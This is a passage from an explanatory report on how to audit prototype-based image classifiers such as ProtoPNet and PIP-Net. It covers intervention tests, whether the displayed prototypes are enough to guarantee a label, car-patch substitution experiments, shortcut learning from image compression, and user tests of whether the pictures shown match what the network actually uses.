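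In deeper networks, later layers can also partly compensate for a change to an earlier one. Khemais takes this point from earlier research on language models, where later layers can change their behaviour after researchers remove an attention layer. ProtoPNet has only a weighted sum after its prototypes, so it cannot compensate unless someone retrains it. In the Prototype Transformer, the layers after the blocked one could compensate, which is one possible reason why many of the effects on "women" were small.

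### Running the test on a ProtoPNet

To audit ProtoPNet, an auditor should replace a prototype's content with other content that leads to a definite prediction. The inversion experiment doesn't carry over directly, because ProtoPNet measures squared distance, which has no sign to reverse. A prototype multiplied by −1 would usually lie far from every patch, so the effect would resemble removing it.

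#### Replacing content

For example, the auditor can replace the stored woodpecker's head with a jay's, as in the earlier example of content dependence. If the extractor and last layer stay the same, photographs of birds with heads like the jay's should gain points for "woodpecker", those with heads like the woodpecker's should lose points, and those with heads like neither should change little. If the two heads differ as much as those of the two sparrows in Chen and colleagues' illustration, a close match to the old head loses about 2.5 points. The label won't change if "woodpecker" leads by more than that, so the auditor should record points as well as labels.

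The auditor has to base the prediction on what the prototypes supposedly represent. If the auditor calculates it from the vectors, ProtoPNet's formula guarantees that it will be correct, just as the brain-signal classifier's formula guaranteed the reversal. One way to avoid this is to have people who have not seen any scores sort the photographs by whether the head looks more like the woodpecker's, the jay's or neither.

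Two replacements can serve as controls. The first is the head of another woodpecker of the same species, which should change little if the prototype encodes what those heads have in common. The second is an unrelated patch that lies as far from the old vector as the jay's head does. Photographs with jay-like heads should gain more from the jay's head than from this patch. If they do not, the auditor has shown only that the old content was useful. Real patches make better controls than random vectors, which may lie far from anything the extractor produces.

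#### Removing groups

To test removal, the auditor can group a species' prototypes by how closely their scores rise and fall together, then remove whole groups. With ten prototypes per species, the auditor can try all 1,024 possible subsets, because the extractor processes each photograph only once and each subset then requires only a new sum. This shows which prototypes are enough on their own to produce the label, which can be removed individually without changing it, and which groups it depends on.

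A group of three wing prototypes then needs to be compared with other sets of three from the same species, which has 120 such sets in all. These controls should usually contribute about as many points as the wing group, which may otherwise look special only because its prototypes carry large weights. With matched controls, the average drop in the species' total can't distinguish the wing group. Removing a set lowers the total by exactly the points that set contributed, so matched sets lower it by about the same amount on average, whatever they encode.

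If the prototypes encode the wing, removing them should lower accuracy on photographs in which the wing is visible and make the classifier confuse those birds with species that have a similar head but a different wing. Removing matched sets should affect different photographs and cause different confusions. The same comparison works for background prototypes, where removal should lower accuracy on birds photographed in their usual surroundings.

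The auditor should make all these measurements with the last layer frozen, then retrain it to test whether other prototypes could replace the changed ones. The audit should report the two results side by side.

#### Including a network that ignores content

The learned readout showed how useful it is to repeat an intervention on a system that looks the same but works differently. For ProtoPNet, the auditor can build such a system by keeping the extractor, replacing all the prototypes with random vectors and retraining the last layer. The auditor displays the nearest training patch for each random vector, as usual, but does not move the vector onto that patch. This network may be quite accurate, and removing its top five prototypes will probably lower its accuracy greatly.

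If the audited network passes the content tests no more often than this one does, the tests are too easy or the displayed cases don't affect its decisions. Wyman and Hirshfield found that independently trained copies of their classifier can reach similar accuracy with different patterns of attention, so the auditor should run the interventions on the deployed network itself, not only on a fresh copy.

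## Checking that the explanation shown to users is the real one

The content tests can cover every stored prototype, but a user sees perhaps ten pictures with a score beside each. Even if a network passes those tests, the display may leave out prototypes the decision depended on, or the pictures may not show what the vectors respond to. Either fault can occur without the other, so the auditor needs a separate check for each.

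### Do the displayed prototypes settle the decision?

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem of missing prototypes with an imaginary network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five stored prototypes, and each class's total is the weighted sum of their scores:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph 1 | Score in photograph 2 |
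|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

The network labels photograph 1 a royal penguin and photograph 2 an emperor penguin. The best match in both is the royal's beak, with a score of 8. A display limited to the best match would therefore show the same picture and the same score as the reason for two different decisions.

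If a display always shows the prototypes with the highest scores, no omitted prototype can score above the lowest one shown. Soria and colleagues use this limit to find how many prototypes are enough to guarantee the predicted label. For each rival class, they consider the worst case, in which every omitted prototype that favours the rival gets its highest possible score and every omitted prototype that favours the predicted class gets zero. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the displayed prototypes guarantee the label. If not, the method adds the prototype with the next highest score and repeats the check.

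In photograph 1, if only the score for the royal penguin's beak is known, the other four prototypes could each score up to 8, and in the worst case the emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which scored 3, lowers the limit for the remaining prototypes to 3, so the royal penguin wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case. These two prototypes are therefore enough to guarantee the classification. The neck patch helps because its score is low, but a display that showed only evidence for the winning class would leave it out because it is evidence for the emperor.

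Soria and colleagues then trained ProtoPNets on seven sets of images, with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many prototypes the guarantee required. These are the averages for five of the sets:

| Images | Stored prototypes | Needed on average | Needed when the label was right | Needed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
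| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The usual display of ten prototypes is enough, on average, only for the digits. For the birds, a user would have to look at 239 pictures, which is too many to be practical.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, but the averages do not quite establish this. If nine in ten correctly labelled cars needed five prototypes and the tenth needed 78, the average would be 12.3, as in the table, although ten prototypes would be enough for most cars. The conclusion is much safer for the birds. An auditor should report the share of photographs for which the actual display is sufficient, which the same calculation provides.

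Wrong labels need more prototypes than correct ones, probably because the winning class tends to have a smaller lead when the network is wrong, and a small lead is easier to overturn. Soria and colleagues suggest using the number of prototypes as a sign of uncertainty. The lead might work just as well and takes only a subtraction to compute.

### How demanding the guarantee is

This method guards against many combinations of scores that could never occur. For example, the worst case allows one of the near-identical wing prototypes from the discussion of redundancy to match a photograph almost perfectly while the other scores zero. But if the two vectors are 0.1 apart and a patch lies 0.2 from the first, the patch must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 from the second. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, the second prototype's score for that patch is then between 2.5 and 4.6.

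Soria and colleagues also built a version that uses these distances. It records individual patch-prototype pairs and works out what each pair implies about the other prototypes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network had only one patch per image, so the two versions are comparable. The average number needed fell from 41.4 to 8.7. Much of the larger figure therefore came from combinations of scores that the positions of the stored prototypes rule out.

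Even with the improvement, the explanations for birds are too long to be readable. Each bird photograph has 49 patches, giving 98,000 possible pairs. Explanations needed an average of 671 pairs for correctly labelled birds and all 98,000 for wrongly labelled ones. This version still allows for patch vectors that no photograph would produce, so these counts are upper limits on what a realistic guarantee would need.

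A less strict test would use real photographs. The auditor can keep the ten displayed scores, take the other 1,990 from another photograph with similar scores on those ten, and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same in 99 of 100 such substitutions, the displayed scores are almost enough to determine it in practice, though they don't guarantee it. If the label changes in 40 of them, the display leaves out something important, and this can't be dismissed as an unrealistic worst case because the substituted scores come from real photographs.

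Neither test depends on what the prototypes encode, so even a network with random vectors for prototypes could pass both.

### Networks that need fewer prototypes

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method in August to networks that measure similarity in other ways. TesNet compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. A Gaussian version of ProtoPNet surrounds each prototype with a bell curve of adjustable width. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes and subtracts a prototype's average match across the image from its best match. The table gives the results for the birds when the method adds prototypes in order of score:

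| Network | Accuracy | Needed on average | Standard deviation | Average share of stored prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 | 16% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 211 | 5% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 | 31% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 | 3% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 | 2% |

PIP-Net needs few prototypes partly because most of its class weights are zero, so most omitted prototypes cannot affect a given class. Its channels also compete at every position, so a strong match with one prototype limits the others. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, found a similar contrast by counting matches. In an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth as high as the best one, compared with only 68 in PIP-Net.

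The standard deviations for PIP-Net and TesNet are more than twice the averages. A few difficult photographs probably raise the averages, and most need fewer prototypes than the averages in the table. ProtoPool needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet but a larger share of those it has, so the raw number and the share can rank designs differently. Soria and colleagues prefer the share for comparing designs, because removing surplus prototypes after training would automatically lower the raw number. The raw number matters more to a user, because it determines how many pictures they have to look at.

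The ranking also changes with the images. On the pets, PIP-Net needed 131 prototypes and ProtoPNet 99. PIP-Net's figure fell to 30 when the selection started with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's total exactly, and added others only to limit the rival classes. On the birds, this order needed 28 per cent of PIP-Net's prototypes, while choosing by score needed 2 per cent. An auditor should therefore try several orders before concluding that no short explanation exists. An auditor should also check more than one training run, since the ProtoPNet in the 2025 study was about as accurate on the birds as this one but needed 239 prototypes, not 314.

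### Bird classifiers that display cars

A display can include every prototype that matters and still show the wrong thing. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how closely the pictures are tied to the decisions by giving bird classifiers prototypes from photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, the transformer design in which each prototype consists of several small pieces. After training a network on birds, they searched 8,144 car photographs for the parts whose vectors best matched each stored prototype, and put those vectors in its place. They then retrained the last layer. For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird that were not in the original data. The table shows the accuracy on birds for three transformers, averaged over five runs:

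| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In the best case, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and the cars did as well as the other birds, though there were four times as many car photographs to choose from, which may have helped. One of the altered networks recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by matching its eye with a car's headlight, a match that scored 3.23 out of 4.

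A patch that looks completely different to a person can supply a vector that works nearly as well, so the picture attached to a vector is only loosely tied to what the vector does in the network. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the pictures are meaningful. Baniecki and Biecek go further and call prototype-based networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", but their experiment doesn't settle that.

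The replacements were the nearest car patches, so some vectors may hardly have changed. One prototype seemed to respond to orange on both birds and cars. If it encodes little besides orange, an orange car illustrates it about as well as an orange bird does, and the network may really be comparing inputs with what the car patch shows. ProtoViT measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If a car piece and a bird piece each have a cosine of 0.95 with the old prototype piece, their cosine with each other must lie between 0.805 and 1. A bird that matched the old prototype well would therefore still match the new one fairly well.

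The retrained last layer also complicates the result, because its weights could have adjusted to suit the new scores, as they might for arbitrary vectors. But a second result in the same study suggests that retraining does not work equally well for all vectors. In a simpler version of the experiment, Baniecki and Biecek assigned the car photographs to bird species at random, so each prototype could be matched only with cars assigned to its own species. They also trained the last layers of these networks afterwards, but accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower than with the nearest car patches.

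To interpret such a substitution, an auditor needs to know how far each vector moved and how accurate the network was before its last layer changed. Repeating the test with randomly chosen car patches would also help. If accuracy stays high with nearby patches and a frozen last layer but drops sharply with random ones, the vectors matter and the pictures are a poor guide to their content. If accuracy recovers with random patches after retraining, the network may be treating its prototypes as arbitrary features. The earlier example of bill length and foliage showed that some changes to the prototypes leave every decision the same, so an auditor can't conclude from an unchanged label that the vectors are unchanged.

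### Noise and compression

Earlier evidence that a prototype's picture can differ from what its vector represents came from altering the input. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They searched for faint noise that would move the match to the stomach without changing any colour value by more than about 3 per cent of its range. The altered photograph looked the same to a person and kept its label, but the network now matched the head prototype strongly to the stomach.

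One experiment added carefully designed noise to 200 correctly labelled photographs for each of two networks, aiming to move any of the five best matches. It succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with one network and 93 per cent with the other. This is a serious weakness if somebody might tamper with the images. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because such noise can mislead almost any image classifier of that period.

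Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with JPEG compression is closer to what might go wrong in practice. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. Three ProtoPNets were 80 to 82 per cent accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50 per cent accurate on the uncompressed originals. If accuracy on the 100 untouched species stayed near 80 per cent, it must have fallen to between 10 and 20 per cent on the others.

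The networks had learned to recognise species partly by traces of image compression, but the displays showed nothing unusual. For a compressed photograph, the software highlighted a sensible part of the bird and matched it with a similar part of another bird. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the best match's score dropped sharply and other prototypes matched better. A doctor using a network trained on scans from two hospitals could see equally convincing pictures while the network relied on the difference between the scanners.

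### Highlights in the wrong place

ProtoPNet's display also highlights the part of the input around the best-matching grid cell. That cell's vector may depend on the whole photograph, not just the highlighted part, so a change to the branch behind a bird can alter the score for its head.

Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark by Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues that tests for this fault by changing the background and measuring how the prototypes' scores respond. It has exposed cases in which the display highlights one region but the network relies on another. Schlinge and colleagues include a similar test in QuanProto, a software library with 22 measures for prototype networks. The test draws a box around the strongest 5 per cent of the highlighted pixels, adds noise to everything outside it, and records whether the highlight moves and the percentage change in the score. If a woodpecker's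 head scored 6.5 before the noise was added and 5.2 after, the score would have fallen by 20 per cent even though the head itself was untouched.

These percentages depend on how close the original match was and on the size of the box. Because ProtoPNet's score rises steeply near a perfect match, the same small change in the features can lower it substantially or hardly at all. Raising the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the score by 17 per cent, while raising it from 1 to 1.02 lowers it by just over 1 per cent. A large box also makes the test easier, and a box around the whole photograph would pass perfectly because nothing would be left outside to disturb. The size of the highlighted area should therefore be reported with the result.

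### Similarity for people and for networks

A correctly placed highlight can still mislead people who misunderstand why two parts match. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. The noise experiment violated this requirement because the network scored a stomach as similar to a head. Compression also violated it, because two versions of a photograph that people can barely tell apart received very different scores.

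In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared people's judgements of similarity with similarity scores from prototype networks. According to Elhadri and colleagues, they found clear disagreement. One of their examples comes from ProtoTree, which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no questions about prototypes. It gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, to matches that may look quite poor to a person.

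A network may be using its prototypes even when people disagree with its matches. It may compare a bird with a stored case by a fine texture that people overlook. The explanation "this part resembles that one" is then true in the network's feature space, but the user draws the wrong conclusion from it. Agreement can be just as misleading, because two beaks that look alike in shape may have matched by colour.

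Confirmation bias makes this worse, because people who see two pictures side by side with a high score tend to look for a resemblance and find one. Baniecki and Biecek's altered network matched black wings with black car doors, a comparison that is easy to accept as sensible once somebody has pointed it out. They warn that their own interpretations of the car prototypes have the same weakness. Asking users whether a match looks reasonable is therefore a poor test of an explanation.

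A better way to find the reason for a match is to change one property of the image, such as its colour, and see whether the score changes. Elhadri and colleagues recommend this over descriptions from a vision-language model, which can identify what two patches share but has no access to the reasons for the network's score.

### Remedies and how designers tested them

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix both faults they had found. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate of their noise from 99.5 to 34 per cent in one network and from 93 to 27 per cent in the other, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points. The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less. They compressed training images at random, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was then about 75 to 78 per cent on both sets of test photographs,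 and the scores changed less when they removed the compression, though the problem did not disappear entirely.

Sacha and colleagues addressed misplaced highlights with a training method that encourages the network to highlight the same place when everything except the prototypical part is hidden. This goal closely resembles their benchmark, so a good benchmark score needs support from another test. Another design, ProtoPFaith, estimates how much each pixel contributed to the match instead of using the enlarged grid.

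Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, changed what the network can see. A separate program divides the photograph into regions, and the network processes a rectangular crop around each region on its own. A prototype that matches one crop cannot draw on anything outside it. The researchers compared this design with others on birds, dogs and cars. For the birds, they also used outlines and labelled body parts to measure where the highlights fell:

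| Network | Accuracy on birds | Share of the bird highlighted | Share of the highlight on background | Consistency of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask | 73.0% | 43% | 30% | 6% |
| ProtoPNet | 68.6% | 10% | 26% | 47% |
| PIP-Net | 74.4% | 5% | 62% | 48% |

The last column measures how consistently a prototype's highlight covers the same body parts across photographs. ProtoMask scores very low, and its prototypes often cover a large part of the bird. The researchers attribute this to the program that divides the photographs, which rarely picks out the same part in different pictures of a species. With ProtoMask, the user can be certain which crop a match came from, but the crop may contain most of the bird, so the user learns little about which feature mattered.

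PIP-Net's row shows why a single score is not enough. Schlinge and colleagues found it the most robust of three designs when they altered the brightness, colour and sharpness of photographs, and it also needs few prototypes. Yet 62 per cent of its highlighted area lies outside the bird. Either it relies heavily on the background or the highlights are wrong, and the overlap figure does not show which. They also tested ProtoPNet's remedy for background prototypes, deleting those that seem unrelated to their species. Deleting about 108 of the 2,000 lowered accuracy by a point and barely changed the overlap with the background.

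Some prototypes respond to two things at once, such as a throat and a head of different colours. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to split them. The method starts from PIP-Net and searches each prototype's best-matching patches for groups with similar features. A user confirms that the groups show different things and assigns patches to each. The software then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, while the rest of the feature extractor stays fixed.

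Michalski and colleagues tested the method on artificial birds built from 26 known parts, so they could count how many combinations of parts appeared among a prototype's ten best matches. They also had people judge the prototypes for real birds, cars and pets before and after splitting. They report that the prototypes became more consistent without a loss of accuracy. Consistent pictures are easier to name, but the name could still be wrong. For example, patches that a user groups as "red throat" might also share a background, and the new copy of the prototype could learn to respond to the background.

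Other designs show several pictures for each prototype or separate colour from shape and texture. Having several pictures narrows down what a prototype might respond to, but the user still has to guess what the pictures have in common. Elhadri and colleagues note that designers rarely ask experts to test explanations on real tasks, because such studies are expensive.

### Testing the display of a ProtoPNet

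Beyond calculating whether the displayed prototypes are sufficient, an auditor can test where each match comes from and what users learn from its picture.

#### Testing the highlighted area

The auditor can replace everything outside the highlighted box with scenery from another photograph, then restore the original surroundings and replace the inside of the box instead. If the highlight is right, the score should change little after the first replacement and fall after the second. As a control, the auditor can replace an equally large area elsewhere on the bird. Real scenery is better than noise, which may disturb the extractor for reasons unrelated to the bird. The auditor should record the squared distance as well as the score, because the score changes steeply near a perfect match and this can distort the comparison.

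#### Testing what users learn

To test the picture itself, the auditor can show people a displayed case and two new photographs, and ask which will score higher on that prototype. Guessing would be right half the time. Both photographs should show the same species, so that people can't succeed just by recognising the bird. The auditor must hide the scores, because seeing a high score encourages people to find a resemblance.

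A second group should see a different patch, such as another head from the same species, in place of the displayed case. If this group predicts the scores equally well, the displayed case is no more informative than another head. The auditor can then repeat the test with photographs that differ only in colour or only in shape to learn which properties people wrongly believe the prototype responds to.
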